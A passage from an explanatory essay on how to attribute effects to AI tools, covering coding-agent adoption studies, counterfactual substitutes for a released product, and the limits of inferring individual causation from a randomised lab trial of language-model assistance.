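Demirer and colleagues conclude with more confidence that better models, rather than practice, drove most of the later gains among early adopters of Claude Code, a coding agent. They looked only at people who adopted it within three weeks of its launch. The effect on these developers' commits levelled off and then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same throughout the period, showed no such rise.

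The timing supports them, but by then everyone in the early group had also had about nine months of practice, and there may be more to learn about using an agent than about using autocomplete. A firmer answer would require giving some developers the new model while others of equal experience kept the old one. Without such a comparison, nobody can attribute an effect measured over a year to the version on sale at the end, because the model changed during that year.

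### What people would have used instead

The share of work that an AI system does can be much larger than the difference it makes. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI writes 29% of the functions (short units of code) that American programmers produce in Python. According to the summary of the study's published data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), this raised output by only 3.6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of functions and the second is a rise in contributions of code. But the most likely reason for such a large gap is that programmers would have written most of that code themselves.

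They might also have used another company's AI. Suppose a new coding agent saves each of its 1,000 users 10 hours a month compared with having no AI, or 10,000 hours in total. If the agent had never come out, 800 of these people would have used a rival product that saves them 9 hours, and the other 200 would have used nothing. The effect of releasing the agent is then

800 × 1 + 200 × 10 = 2,800 hours

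The company could truthfully advertise the 10,000 hours, but it should not claim that its decision to release the agent created them. Similarly, a company that withholds a model prevents misuse only where people can't find a good enough substitute for the model. As with the shop's two refund programs, adding up each company's separate effect can greatly understate the effect of the whole industry.

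None of the three main studies measures the effect of one product in this sense. Hong and colleagues blocked all language models for their comparison group, but measuring what one company's model added would have required a group with access to every model except that one. Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. This is sensible for measuring what the new tools have changed, but it compares 2025 adopters with 2024 developers, who had older AI tools and could not choose a rival agent. Their separate estimates for commits, 199% for Claude Code and 94% for OpenAI's Codex, don't show what a developer would gain by switching from one to the other, since different kinds of people may have chosen each.

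### From the average to a single case

We can learn little from the laboratory trial about whether a participant who had language models and succeeded in growing cells needed the models to do so. If we round the observed rates and treat them as exact, then out of 100 people like the participants, 69 succeed with language models and 55 succeed without. If all 55 are among the 69, only 14 of the successes depended on the models. But if the models helped all 45 people who would otherwise have failed, and hindered 31 who would have succeeded without them, then 45 of the 69 successes depended on the models. The chance that any one success did so is therefore between 20% and 65%. A larger trial of the same kind would estimate the ends of that range more exactly but would not narrow it.

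The nearly equal results on the core tasks also don't show how the models affected each person. The models may have enabled a few people to succeed and caused a similar number to fail by giving them wrong DNA sequences, as they often did. Partly for this reason, Bottou and colleagues estimate only averages, which randomised experiments can measure.

Inferring the effect of a single output from the effect of a whole deployment is even harder. Participants with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 over the 39 sessions. Even if we knew that someone would have failed without access, we would not know which replies mattered, or whether any single reply did, since the next one might have corrected a bad answer or repeated a good one.
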